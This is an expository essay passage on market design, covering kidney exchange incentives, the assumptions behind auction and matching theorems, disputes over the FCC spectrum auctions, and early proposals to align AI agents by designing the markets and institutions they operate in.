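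New England surgeons who discussed the plan with the economists wanted a simpler system, because they could manage exchanges between only two pairs and regarded all compatible kidneys as about equally good. The three economists redesigned the system on those terms in *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* (2005). Patients no longer had to rank kidneys, and their surgeons only had to say which ones were acceptable. Under the new rule, no patient could gain by hiding a willing donor or rejecting a kidney she could use.

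In modern form, the clearinghouse's problem is to choose a set of cycles and chains that do not overlap. Let x(c) equal 1 if the clearinghouse carries out exchange c and 0 if it does not, and let w(c) be the sum of the weights it attaches to the transplants in that exchange. It then solves:

maximise the sum of w(c) · x(c) over all possible exchanges c, with each patient and donor in at most one chosen exchange

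If every transplant has a weight of 1, the solution is simply the largest possible number of transplants.

Clearinghouses usually limit cycles to three pairs, because longer cycles need more operating rooms and are more likely to include a failed match. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) estimates that about a fifth of proposed transplants fail when doctors and patients review them, and another fifth in the final blood tests. If failures are independent, each transplant has a 64 percent chance of passing both stages. A two-way exchange then goes ahead 41 percent of the time, a three-way exchange 26 percent, and a ten-way exchange about 1 percent.

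The limit makes the computation harder. A pool of 100 pairs could contain as many as 4,950 two-way and 323,400 three-way exchanges. Fast methods exist if the clearinghouse allows only two-way exchanges, or if it allows cycles of any length, but with a limit of three, no known method is fast for every possible pool. In practice, software works well on pools of the size that kidney exchange programs have.

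The limit prevents few transplants. *Efficient Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2007) showed that in a large pool where only blood type matters, no exchange needs more than four pairs. In *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (2014), Ashlagi and Roth added antibodies to the model and found that three pairs were enough.

### Why hospitals keep their easy pairs

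All these results take the pool of pairs as given. Barter requires each side to have what the other wants, which is unlikely when only a few people are trading. A market is thick if it has enough participants at one time for good matches to exist. One exchange that received every pair in the country would be much thicker than any of the separate markets created by a hundred hospitals each arranging swaps among their own patients.

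The first designs treated patients and their surgeons as the participants. As exchange spread, hospitals came to make the important decisions about which pairs to send to a shared pool. Ashlagi and Roth illustrate the problem with two hospitals that have two pairs each. City Hospital could arrange a swap between its own pairs. County Hospital can't match its pairs with each other, but the clearinghouse could put both in a three-way exchange with one of City's. That gives three transplants, one more than City's swap, so a clearinghouse that maximises transplants will choose it.

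City Hospital then gets one transplant, although it could have done two alone. This violates its participation constraint, so it does better to withhold both pairs and match them itself. County's patients then get no transplants, and the total falls to two. City's surgeons have the same incentive to withhold as the station owners who kept licences from the FCC to make more money, but the surgeons are doing the best they can for their patients.

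Ashlagi and Roth proposed that the clearinghouse guarantee each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. In the two-hospital example, this guarantee reduces the number of transplants by a third, but in a large pool the loss is almost zero. They simulated 16 hospitals with about ten pairs each. With all pairs in the pool, the clearinghouse arranged an average of 88.8 transplants without the guarantee and 88.1 with it. When hospitals instead kept every pair they could match internally, the average total was 76.9.

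The guarantee alone does not make full participation safe, because O donors are scarce. In an A–O pair, the patient has type A and the donor has type O. These pairs are rare in an exchange because the donor can usually give directly to the patient, so they join only when antibodies prevent it. O–A pairs are common because a type O patient cannot take a type A kidney. An additional A–O pair allows two more transplants, one for its own patient and one for an O patient who would otherwise go without. Adding an O–A pair does not increase the number of transplants, because it only competes with other O–A pairs for the same few O kidneys.

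A hospital with an A–O pair may therefore hold it back, send its O–A pairs to the exchange, and then match the A–O pair with one the exchange left unmatched. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver had shown in unpublished notes in 2007 that a rule can't be strategy-proof for hospitals, and so can't completely prevent such tactics, if it never leaves a possible transplant undone and always gives hospitals at least what they could achieve alone. This is true even when only two-way exchanges are allowed.

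Ashlagi and Roth proposed giving hospitals credit for the useful pairs they submit. For each hospital, their bonus mechanism first reserves O kidneys for as many of its O–A pairs as it could have matched on its own. The mechanism then distributes the remaining O kidneys by a lottery in which every hospital has one ticket for each of its O–A pairs, including those already served.

In their worked example, a hospital has one A–O pair and two O–A pairs, and the other hospitals together have two A–O pairs and four O–A pairs. If the hospital withholds its A–O pair, it can expect 2.53 transplants. If it submits the pair, it can expect 2.6, because one of its O–A pairs is sure of a kidney and the other still benefits from both lottery tickets. In large pools of fairly small hospitals, no hospital can gain more than a negligible amount on average by withholding pairs if the others submit all of theirs.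 This is weaker than strategy-proofness, but it may be enough, because a hospital rarely knows exactly which pairs the others have.

### Lost transplants

By the early 2010s, Michael Rees, the surgeon who had led the ten-transplant chain, was warning that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem". To measure the problem, Agarwal and colleagues obtained anonymous records of all American kidney transplants between January 2008 and early December 2014. This data showed which transplants were exchanges but not who had arranged them, so the researchers used date, hospital, blood type and tissue type to match it with the records of the three largest platforms.

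Sixty-two percent of exchange transplants in that period took place within a single hospital, without any of the three platforms. The hospitals gave 22.8 percent of the O kidneys in these exchanges to patients who did not have type O blood, compared with 6.5 percent at the National Kidney Registry. About half of the Registry's non-O recipients, but almost none of the hospitals', had so many antibodies that almost no other kidney would have suited them. If the hospitals had used O kidneys as carefully as the Registry, about 250 more people would have received transplants over the seven years.

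This count includes only one kind of waste. To estimate the whole loss, the researchers built a simulation of the Registry, based on its records from 2012 to 2014, in which patients and donors arrived, received offers, failed tests and left. They then varied the number of arrivals to see how a pool's size affects the share of donors whose kidneys it can use.

| | Donors per year | Transplants per donor |
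|---|---|---|
| Median hospital running its own exchanges | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital larger than 90 percent of the others | 27 | 0.29 |
| Largest single-hospital programme (Methodist, San Antonio) | 109 | 0.42 |
| National Kidney Registry | about 530 | 0.51 |

The median hospital's nine donors produce one to two transplants a year when matched within the hospital, and would produce four to five at the Registry's rate. Across all hospitals, the gap was about 500 transplants a year, when the national total was about 800. More cautious assumptions reduced the gap to 240, so the researchers estimated a possible increase of 30 to 63 percent. Doubling the Registry's size would raise its rate only to about 0.55, which suggests that the country could have two or three large platforms without losing many transplants.

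The evidence that hospitals wasted O kidneys is strong because it comes from actual operations. The larger estimates depend on a model. Nobody outside a hospital knows how many pairs it could have submitted, so the researchers inferred the number from the exchanges it carried out, assuming at first that its patients resembled the Registry's. Another reason for caution is that Ashlagi had written matching software for several platforms and had worked with the Registry. But the main result follows from biology, since a small pool seldom contains two pairs that can exchange kidneys, and it held up when the researchers changed their assumptions about patients and failure rates.

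Agarwal and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. One is that platforms don't reward hospitals according to how many transplants their pairs add. An A–O pair whose patient has few antibodies added 1.34 transplants to the Registry's total but had only an 80 percent chance of being matched. A hospital with two such pairs can do two transplants itself or expect 1.6 from the platform, even though submitting both would add about 2.7 across the system. Pairs that are hard to match because of their blood types, such as O–A, added only about 0.05 transplants each but had a 36 percent chance of a match.

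The researchers suggested a points system. For each submission, a platform would give the hospital one point per transplant the submission makes possible, and it would deduct a point whenever one of the hospital's patients received a kidney. The hospital could then use points earned from an easy-to-match pair to get a kidney for a hard-to-match patient. Points work like prices, but a hospital can use them only for transplants for its own patients.

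The other cause is cost, since hospitals pay for extra testing and staff time, and the Registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant. These sums are small compared with the value of a transplant to society, which one analysis put at $1.1 million, mostly from longer and healthier lives. But a hospital collects only $100,000 to $160,000 per transplant and spends most of that on the operation. Many small hospitals sent no patients to any national platform, although they had the fewest matches to lose by joining. Better rewards for submissions would not be enough to attract them, so the researchers also recommended reimbursing the costs. A government could instead require hospitals to submit all their pairs, but Ashlagi and Roth doubted that legislators would want to dictate how doctors treat individual patients.

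Some incentives have changed since 2014. The Registry began experimenting with rewards for hospitals that submit easy-to-match pairs. In July 2025 Medicare, which pays for most American kidney care, began a six-year trial that adjusts payments to about 100 transplant hospitals, partly according to how many kidneys they transplant. The trial gives these hospitals more reason to find matches for their patients, but it pays just as much for an internal swap that wastes an O kidney as for a swap with another hospital. Other groups are trying to recruit donors directly. In June, Donate Life America (2026) announced the first living donation from its partnership with the Registry.

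Some single hospitals now have much larger exchange programmes than those in the American data. KFSH (2026), a specialist hospital in Riyadh, reports that it performed 130 exchange transplants in 2025, compared with 73 at all 23 Canadian centres combined and 94 at the busiest American centre. These figures come from the hospital's press release and do not show how many of its pairs went unmatched. Still, they suggest that thickness depends on how many pairs are pooled, whether by a single hospital or a national platform.

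### Who sets the weights

The clearinghouse's formula needs a weight for every transplant, and economics does not determine what the weights should be. Platforms typically give extra weight to children and to patients whose antibodies make them hard to match. If a child's transplant counts for 3 and an adult's for 1, the software will give up two adult transplants to arrange one for a child. The Registry used small weights that mostly broke ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. With two-way exchanges alone, the clearinghouse can serve patients in any order of priority and still arrange the maximum number of transplants.

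Committees of doctors and administrators have usually chosen the weights. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and four co-authors surveyed the public instead. They first asked people recruited online which facts about a patient ought to matter. From the answers they built eight patient profiles, which varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major health problem, or skin cancer in remission). Other participants then saw two profiles at a time and chose who should get the kidney.

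The researchers used a standard statistical model to turn these choices into a score for each profile, with higher scores for profiles that people chose more often. They still maximised the number of transplants first and used the scores only to break ties. In simulations, patients with favoured profiles received kidneys noticeably more often than under a rule that ignored profiles. The results depended mainly on how the scores ranked the eight profiles and little on their exact values.

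Breaking ties can decide who lives. A–O pairs are so useful that an efficient solution will nearly always include them, so the ties are mostly among patients like Carla, who have type O and compete for a few kidneys. The public's opinion of drinkers would therefore mainly affect drinkers with type O. The participants were also not a representative sample of the public, and few are likely to have had kidney disease. They had to choose even if they thought two patients had equal claims, and a single set of scores doesn't show how much they disagreed.

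A deeper objection is that the preferences a survey measures may include prejudice. Many people would have objected if the researchers had used race, whatever the participants had answered. The researchers avoided this by selecting the attributes themselves after the first survey, so their own judgement shaped the result. Their method is still easier to check than a committee's decision, because anyone can see the questions and how the answers became weights. It would be safer to give such results as evidence to a body that can reject them and must give its reasons than to feed them directly into the software.

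### Pairs from poorer countries

Designers have also tried to make the market thicker by including patients from other countries. In many countries, patients with a willing and compatible donor die because they can't pay for surgery. In *Kidney Exchange to Overcome Financial Barriers to Kidney Transplantation* (2017), Rees, Roth and others proposed bringing such pairs into American exchanges. They reported on a Filipino couple in which the husband received an American donor's kidney in the United States at no cost to him, and his wife gave one of hers to an American patient, which continued a chain. American funds also paid for his care after he returned home.

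The scheme could pay for itself, because a transplant saves about $270,000 compared with keeping an American patient on dialysis, and part of that saving could cover the foreign pair's costs. The scheme could be especially productive because a compatible pair from abroad may include a blood type O donor, the kind American exchanges lack most.

Francis Delmonico, who had directed New England's pioneering exchange programme, became a leading opponent of global exchange. In 2017 he and the surgeon Nancy Ascher argued that it would exploit people in poor countries. The foreign donor gives a kidney that her husband could have used directly, and in return she gets medical care that others pay for. Critics regard this care as disguised payment. They also fear that traffickers could pass off a paid stranger as a relative, and that donors would not get proper care once they were home. Another difficulty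 is that a programme looking for useful blood types may save a poor patient whose wife has type O but not his neighbour, whose wife has type AB.

Francesca Minerva, Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer defended the idea in *The Lancet* in 2019. Supporters point out that both patients get a kidney and both donors help someone they love, as in any exchange, and that refusing the couple would leave the husband to die. In response to fears of trafficking, they cite checks on each pair's relationship and money set aside for later care. A handful of closely watched cases can't show whether such checks would work in countries with weak institutions.

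The two sides also disagree about what voluntary participation proves. Global exchange easily meets the participation constraint, because the couple is far better off with the scheme than without it. Defenders take this as a strong reason to allow global exchange. Critics think it mainly shows how bad the couple's alternatives are, and that an offer that improves on them may still be unfair.

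## What the designers had to assume

The theorems behind the school, spectrum and kidney designs describe a simplified world, and each design worked only as far as the real world resembled it. Eight of their assumptions matter most. Some are premises in a proof, and others are so basic that theorists seldom state them. Each has failed in some human setting, and designers repaired many of the failures, though the repairs usually had drawbacks. Anyone applying the same approach to AI agents needs to check whether these assumptions hold for them too.

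### 1. A bounded allocation problem

A designer must list everything the mechanism will decide, such as which pupil gets which place. A proof that honesty is safe compares what a participant gets from different reports, counting only results on that list. Suppose Ana will bid against Ben again next month. Even under the second-price rule, she may bid low for today's painting to hide how keen she is, because her bid also affects next month's bidding, which is not on the list.

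California's partly designed electricity market was divided between free wholesale prices and regulated consumer prices. Roth explains that electricity is unusually hard to divide in this way. Generating and transmitting power are different businesses, but nobody can use one without the other. A plant that is already running produces power more cheaply than one that has to start cold, so the cost of power in one hour depends on the hours before it.

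Suppose a utility pays 30 cents for a unit of electricity but may charge its customers only 6. It loses 24 cents on every unit, and its customers have no reason to use less, so their demand does not help bring the wholesale price down. Such a gap brought California's utilities close to bankruptcy, and Roth calls the state's market an "unworkable hybrid". Better wholesale rules alone could not have removed the danger, since any large rise in wholesale prices would have had the same effect.

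Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by selling things that belong together as one item. The first American spectrum auction was for two-way paging. The central transmitter is powerful and can use a noisy frequency, but the pager is weak and needs a quiet one to reply. The FCC therefore sold the two frequencies as a single licence, so that no bidder could win only one of them. This approach requires the designer to know in advance what belongs together. The FCC knew how pagers worked, but not which regions each phone company wanted to combine.

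### 2. An accepted objective

Theory can show whether any rules achieve a given goal, but someone has to choose the goal first. This choice was easy in the doctors' match because, according to Roth, the interested parties found the evidence for stable clearinghouses so convincing that they discussed only which stable procedure to use.

Congress wanted the spectrum auctions to promote efficiency, new technology and opportunities for favoured bidders, and to avoid an excessive concentration of licences. The Clinton administration also had political goals. In *Progress in Economics*, the philosophers of science Alexandrova and Northcott recount that Vice-President Al Gore's team hoped deregulation would bring about an information revolution. The team also saw a chance to weaken the big communications firms, traditionally large donors to the Republicans, by letting new companies take some of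 their business.

The FCC dealt with the conflict by turning some of these aims into limits and discounts. No firm could hold more than 45 megahertz in any area, and favoured bidders received credits of between 10 and 40 percent. This gave the economists a problem they could work on. But the size of a discount sets how much efficiency the public gives up to help small firms, and no theorem determines how much that should be. People could perhaps settle a single discount by vote, much as colleagues can settle an office temperature. If they chose among bundles of aims, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply. Hitzig's gap between formal conditions and justice is the same difficulty in school choice.

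### 3. An authority that can impose rules and bind itself

Honesty is safe only if the authority still follows its rules after reading the reports. In the second-price auction, the seller learns from Ana's bid that she would pay up to 10, but the rule lets him charge her only Ben's 8. If he could secretly enter a false bid of 9.90, she would have to pay that instead. A bidder who expects this will treat the sale as a first-price auction and bid less than her value. Commitment is a designer's ability to bind itself to the announced rules so that it cannot exploit what it learns.

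Keeping such a promise can embarrass a government. In the early 1990s New Zealand sold licences under the second-price rule without setting a minimum price. A university student won the licence for a small-town television station with a bid of $5 and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid. Roth cites this as one reason the FCC avoided a second-price auction, in which critics could see that firms had paid less than they were willing to. An ascending auction avoids this problem because the bidding stops when the runner-up drops out, so nobody learns how much more the winner would have paid.

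Switzerland had the opposite problem in 2000, when its rules committed it to a bad sale. It offered four licences and at first attracted nine bidders, but competition from the established companies discouraged the weaker ones. Just before the auction only four were left, and they looked likely to pay the very low minimum prices. The government tried to postpone the sale and ended up in court, because it had not reserved the right to cancel for this reason. The licences sold for a fifteenth of what the government had hoped for. A higher minimum price, announced beforehand, would have protected it without breaking any promise.

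If commitment matters this much, someone has to make the authority and its officials keep the rules. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) disputed the common claim that an equilibrium enforces itself because nobody can gain by changing only her own strategy. He argued that this claim considers only legal strategies, those the rules allow. People can also cheat or bribe officials, and he called the game that includes these options the true game. Enforcement succeeds when legal strategies are more attractive than illegal ones.

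Suppose a firm can earn 2 by bidding honestly, or 8 by bribing an official to show it the other bids. If the firm has a one in ten chance of being caught and keeps the 8 either way, honesty pays better only if the fine exceeds 60.

However, the official who imposes the fine may be the one who took the bribe. A second official can watch the first, but then someone must watch the second, and no society has enough guardians to continue this forever. Hurwicz suggested several ways to end the regress. Some people, whom he called intervenors, have both the power to correct officials and the integrity to use it well. Three guards can watch one another in a circle. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption, which gives supervisors a reason to control their staff. Officials may also fight corruption to advance their careers. In one of his examples, agency staff shared bribes with their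 supervisors until ambitious higher judicial officials set up a sting operation against them.

Hurwicz called this evidence "casual empiricism" and gave Prohibition as an example of a law that the authorities never managed to enforce. His argument shows that the regress can end, but not whether it will end in a particular country. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, also treats an institution as something that people enforce within a larger game. Rules can also lapse without corruption. In San Francisco, staff apparently never implemented the design that the school board chose.

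### 4. Preferences formed outside the mechanism

Designers treat preferences as part of the environment, which exists before the rules and does not depend on them. They can therefore compare two sets of rules by asking what the same people would do under each.

The assumption fails when people do not yet know what they want. American medical students who accepted jobs two years early had seen too little clinical medicine to choose a career. Ending early hiring gave students time to form the preferences they reported to the match. Spectrum bidders were in a similar position because nobody knew what the new services would earn. One paging licence sold for $80 million in 1994, $20 million in 1999 and less than $4 million in a liquidation sale in 2001. Such a fall shows that a bidder's "value" could be a guess about the future, which she might want to revise after seeing other people's guesses.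 Roth cautions that it does not prove the first buyer suffered from the winner's curse.

The FCC therefore let firms watch one another's bids over many rounds. This helps only if firms bid early enough to reveal something, and a small detail of the rules can determine whether they do. Auctions on eBay ended at a fixed time, while those on Amazon continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Roth reports that he and Axel Ockenfels found that bids were concentrated very near the end on eBay but not on Amazon. Early bids on eBay were also a poorer guide to the final price than those on Amazon. The same difference appeared in a laboratory experiment in which only the closing rule varied. The activity rule in the spectrum auctions was meant to keep firms from waiting to bid.

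A mechanism can also change who takes part and what they own. Private equity firms bought television stations because they expected the FCC to hold an auction. A designer who studies only those who owned stations before the auction was announced will predict the wrong bids.

### 5. Participants who can be identified and counted

Under the VCG rule, bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, but the proof assumes that each name belongs to a different bidder. Suppose one bidder offers 10 for two items together and nothing for either alone, and a rival values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 8.

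The rival can do better by entering under two names and bidding 10 for one item under each. The bids total 20, so both names win. Each pays W − V, the loss that its presence causes the others. The others could get a total value of 10 without the first name, and they still get 10 with it because the second name wins its item. The first name therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and so does the second. The rival gains 8, the seller loses 8 in revenue, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

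The trick carries some risk. If a third bidder had offered 9 for one of the items, the rival would have paid 9 for a pair worth only 8 to him. But he needs no partner, and on the internet a second name may require only another email address. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed that even a bidder who would win honestly can profit from using a second name. If she values each of two items at 7 and someone else offers 12 for the pair, she pays 12 under one name. Under two names, each bidding 7 for one item, she pays 5 for each item, or 10 in total.

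Changing the payment formula cannot fully solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for several items can always be Pareto efficient and also make it a dominant strategy to bid honestly under one name. In a numerical version of their proof, Carla always offers 12 for items A and B together and nothing for either alone.

1. Ana wants only A and Ben wants only B, and each values the item at 7. They should win, because 14 is more than 12. Ana would still have won with any bid above 5, and nobody has to pay more than she bids. If the rule charged her more than 5, she could therefore gain by bidding less. The same is true of Ben, so together they pay at most 10.
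2. Now Ben is absent, and Ana values each item at 7 and the pair at 14. She should win both. If the rule charged her more than 10, she could pose as the two bidders from the first case and pay at most 10. A rule that is safe against false names must therefore charge her no more than 10.
3. Finally, Ana values each item at 5.50 and the pair at 11. Carla should win. But if Ana claims to value each item at 7, she gets both for at most 10 and gains at least 1. Honesty is no longer safe for her.

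Under the VCG rule, bidders cannot gain by bidding under false names if they all treat the items as substitutes and the auctioneer accepts only bids consistent with this. Items are substitutes, for example, when the units are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

When items are complements, a designer can give up some efficiency to keep bidders from gaining by using false names. Selling everything as one bundle in a second-price auction does this, because a bidder's second name can only raise the price she pays, but two people who want different items can't both get them. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes another safe auction that does better than bundling in simulations, though it does not guarantee an efficient result.

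Mechanisms designed for people mostly rely on someone outside the mechanism to check identities. A school district can ask for a birth certificate, and a made-up patient can't show up for surgery. It is harder to tell how many separate companies are taking part. The FCC, for example, had to trace the funding of two apparently small bidders to find that it came from DISH.

### 6. Limited coordination among participants

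Checking identities does not stop two real people from colluding. Yokoo and colleagues give an example in which bidders cannot gain by using false names under the VCG rule. The first bidder values item A at 10, item B at 9 and the pair at 18, and the second values A at 9, B at 10 and the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each gets their favourite item and pays 8. If they agree to bid only on their favourites, they get the same items and pay nothing.

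Some bidders for spectrum signalled to each other through the last digits of their bids or by making bids and withdrawing them, and the FCC limited withdrawals. In Switzerland, joint-bidding agreements let two companies decide which licence each would take without raising the other's price, which Klemperer called "officially-sanctioned collusion". Several European auctions followed mergers between companies that might otherwise have bid against each other. Bidding rules cannot prevent a merger, so a government that wants more bidders has to use competition law.

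Britain originally planned to auction four mobile licences, but four companies already ran networks, and officials feared that they would divide the licences among themselves. Officials considered adding a final round of sealed bids, which had done well in experiments, but the government instead added a fifth licence. There were then more licences than established companies, which gave newcomers a better reason to compete. The auction's unprecedented revenue is weak evidence for the design, because Germany raised even more in total with an auction that some economists had criticised for discouraging newcomers.

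Designers of matching markets have tried to make sure that small groups can't gain by arranging their own matches outside the market. Stability guarantees this for any pair of one hospital and one applicant. It is harder to achieve for a hospital that controls a group of kidney patients and donors and can match them internally.

### 7. Outside enforcement of rights and results

A mechanism may determine that Ana gets the painting and pays 8, but someone still has to collect the money and hand over the painting. Hurwicz therefore counted having the money, information and legislation needed to run a rule as part of implementing it.

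Australia neglected this when it auctioned satellite television licences in 1993. It asked for no deposit and set no penalty for failing to pay. If a winner withdrew, the licence went to the next-highest bid. An unknown company outbid the large media firms, but it had also made the next-highest bid and the one after that. According to Roth, the company withdrew its bids one after another until it got two licences for far less than it had first offered. The affair delayed pay television by nearly a year.

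With this case in mind, the FCC required deposits and made anyone who withdrew a winning bid pay the difference if the licence sold for less. A bidder who withdraws a bid of 100 and then gets the licence for 60 owes another 40, so she saves nothing. The rule still depends on courts to enforce it. NextWave kept other companies from getting its licences for years because bankruptcy law took precedence over the FCC's right to cancel them.

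Kidney exchange has much less enforcement, since nobody would force a reluctant donor into surgery. Hospitals instead timed the operations so that a broken promise did less harm. Hurwicz noted that physical arrangements can replace guardians, such as spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit.

### 8. The chance to test and revise

Designers expected to make mistakes, even though a rule should work the first time people use it if its theorem's assumptions hold. Before the first spectrum auction, the experimental economist Charles Plott and his team at the California Institute of Technology tested the procedures in three stages. First, students bid in mock auctions on the FCC's software, using values the experimenters assigned. The team then paid the same students to look for ways to derail the auction, such as withdrawing and then starting to bid again.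 Finally, a separate program repeated the FCC software's calculations to check for errors.

Experiments had also shown that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the FCC could safely speed up or slow down the bidding once the auction had begun. By 2002 it had run more than two dozen auctions in this format, with many small changes along the way. It was then planning to let each firm bid on at most 12 packages of licenses, a cap meant to limit both the computing problem and the room for tactical bids.

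A government that sells most of its spectrum at once has no such chance to learn from its own errors. It can learn from other countries, as the FCC did from Australia, or test its rules in laboratory experiments first. But the students in those experiments play for small sums, and a company with billions at stake can hire experts to find weaknesses that the students missed.

Revising an auction's rules can also weaken the commitment to them. Firms that expect new rules may bid with the next auction in mind. The FCC reduced this problem by making most changes between auctions and by reserving in advance the right to change the pace of a sale.

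### What explains the spectrum auctions' success

People disagree about what deserves the credit for the auctions, because they depended on much besides theorems. Preston McAfee and John McMillan, who had both worked on the 1994 design, wrote that the FCC chose its new format because theorists predicted it would make bidding more competitive and match licences to firms better. They quoted magazines that called the result a triumph for game theory.

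Alexandrova and Northcott examined each decision and found that theory often gave reasons both for and against the same choice. Open bidding reduces the winner's curse, but it also makes collusion easier, and no model showed which effect would be larger. Whether to allow package bids depended on how strongly the licences complemented one another, which nobody knew. No model described the whole auction, with its hundreds of licences, limited budgets and inexperienced bidders. McMillan himself acknowledged that theory had limits and that the designers had to use their judgement.

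Plott's experiments provided evidence for some of those judgements. In auctions where the price rose until one bidder was left, people sometimes stayed in only to make a competitor pay more. They did this more when they knew that rivals were still bidding, which in a shared room they could learn from the click of a key. The effect of one rule also depended on the other rules and on details of the software, so Plott retested the rules and software together after each significant change.

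The philosopher Francesco Guala likewise gives experiments and case-by-case adjustment more credit than theorems. He describes how researchers used laboratory experiments to judge whether the real auction was efficient. They had assigned the laboratory bidders' values, so they could check that the right bidders won. Prices in the real auction then followed a very similar path to those in the laboratory. This is only indirect evidence that the real auction was efficient, because the researchers had to guess the companies' values when they set up the comparison.

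Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that a model gives designers an unfinished hypothesis, such as "open auctions reduce the winner's curse under conditions still to be found". Experimenters complete it by finding rules, software and procedures under which it is true. On this view, a design that works in one auction may fail in the next, so designers must test again when the setting changes. Weisman (2020), in *Auction Theory e Ingeniería Económica*, compares designers to the Romans, who built bridges before anyone had a theory of bridges. Most of those bridges fell, and theory later explained why the others stood. He thinks economic theory mainly shows what is impossible and suggests things to try. The doctors' match fits his account, because the profession adopted its procedure 11 years before Gale and Shapley published theirs.

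In the 2007 collection *Do Economists Make Markets?*, Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah argue that telecom firms' interests shaped the auction design. Many of the economists who advised the FCC worked for companies that planned to bid. Milgrom and Wilson represented Pacific Bell, and McAfee represented Airtouch. In *Designs on the Mechanism* (2005), Nik-Khah had found no consensus in existing accounts about what game theory contributed or how well the auctions had performed.

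The argument over package bids shows how much a company could gain from a technical rule. Suppose a national company offers 10 for two regional licences together, and two regional companies value one licence each at 7. The regional companies should win because their values add up to 14, but each pays what it bids, so each would like to bid 3.50 and have the other bid 7. If both bid low, the national company wins. Package bids can therefore favour large companies, but without them a company that needs several licences may end up with only some of them. The FCC did not allow package bids in 1994.

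The designers concede part of the criticism. McAfee and McMillan concluded that "the real value of the theory is in developing intuition". Roth agrees that theory was less closely connected to the final design in the auctions than in the doctors' match, and he had always argued that designers also need experiments and computation. He left it to historians to find out whether the economists on each side of the debate over package bidding represented firms with predictable interests. He also admitted that designers have a professional interest in seeing their own designs adopted. But he considers politics part of design, and he pointed out that the FCC consulted widely while its own staff made the final decisions.

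This is a good answer to the claim that theorems alone did not produce the auctions, because few designers say they did. It is a weaker answer to the claim about interests. The companies wanted different things and could attack one another's proposals, which made it harder for any one of them to dictate the rules. Customers had no bids to prepare and no consultants, so they had to rely on the FCC. Weyl (2020), a former academic economist at Microsoft, made a related complaint that the incentive auction brought private equity firms hundreds of millions in profits and taxpayers a disappointing result. He held the market design community partly responsible, but warned that secrecy around the auction might have led him to get some facts wrong.

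## Proposals to align AI agents by designing their institutions

Since 2025, several research groups have proposed changing the shared rules that AI agents face, much as the medical profession changed the rules for its hospitals and students. Most of the proposals are still plans, with many parts unbuilt. People use the phrase "mechanism design for AI" for three different jobs, so the proposals differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

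### Three jobs with one name

One use of mechanism design is to set incentives during training. A developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring ones become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores reflect the judgements of people who compared earlier answers. Like a mechanism, the scoring rule rewards some behaviours over others, but it also changes what the model is inclined to do, whereas the designers of the school and spectrum systems had to work with preferences they could not change.

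Another task is to write rules for agents in a shared market, such as who may bid for computing time and what the winner pays. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants that want the same hotel room for their users. One assistant gives up the room in exchange for digital currency from the other, which it can spend on requests its own user cares about more.

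Designing institutions for a society of both people and agents is a much larger job. These institutions include liability law, insurance, regulators and some way for the public to decide what it wants agents to do.

Only this larger job is society-level alignment. Suppose the assistants in the hotel example belong to Ana and Ben and have struck a bargain that suits both users. The market has worked, but Carla may have no assistant and find every room taken, and the hotel may have dismissed the staff who used to handle bookings. Rules for bidding do not determine what anyone owes Carla or the staff.

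### An economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. They expect one to develop unplanned and to be closely connected to the human economy. They worry about this connection because software trades faster than people can react. For example, trading programs probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices.

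They would therefore put a partial barrier between the two economies, for example by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. A complete barrier would make the agents useless to people. Even a partial one is hard to arrange, because how much the two economies mix depends on the choices of many companies and governments.

Agents behind the barrier could bid for shared resources with equal budgets, an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The aim is to pass his envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 credits. An hour on a fast computer costs 60 and access to a dataset costs 40. Ana's agent buys the hour and keeps 40 credits, and Ben's buys the dataset and keeps 60. Neither has reason to envy the other, because each could have afforded what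 the other has. Unlike justified envy in school choice, this test involves no priorities.

Equal budgets do not make the agents equally good at bidding. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so a richer user with a better agent could still have an advantage. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one. The envy test does not make honest bidding safe either, since buyers can still gain from demand reduction when there are few of them.

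A user who registers twice would get two budgets. To prevent this, the group suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. The proof might be an iris scan or the word of acquaintances who vouch for one another in a network. The group recommends starting with small pilots, such as running a university's energy grid or sharing out water in one farming district, where designers could learn from mistakes.

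### Agents that search and bargain for people

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) look at the same markets from the user's side. They start from Ronald Coase's observation that using a market has costs, because someone has to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. An AI agent may soon do much of this for almost nothing.

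AI agents that cost little to run could make practical some designs that used to be attractive only in theory. Under the VCG rule, for instance, a bidder must state a value for every package of goods she might want, which is too much work for a person but perhaps not for software. An agent could also draft a list of schools for a parent who has no time to compare hundreds of them. But the agent first has to learn what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout. The buyer may be unable to state all her wishes, and the agent may misunderstand those she states. The agent could then report the wrong preferences even under a strategy-proof rule, which only removes the incentive to misreport them deliberately.

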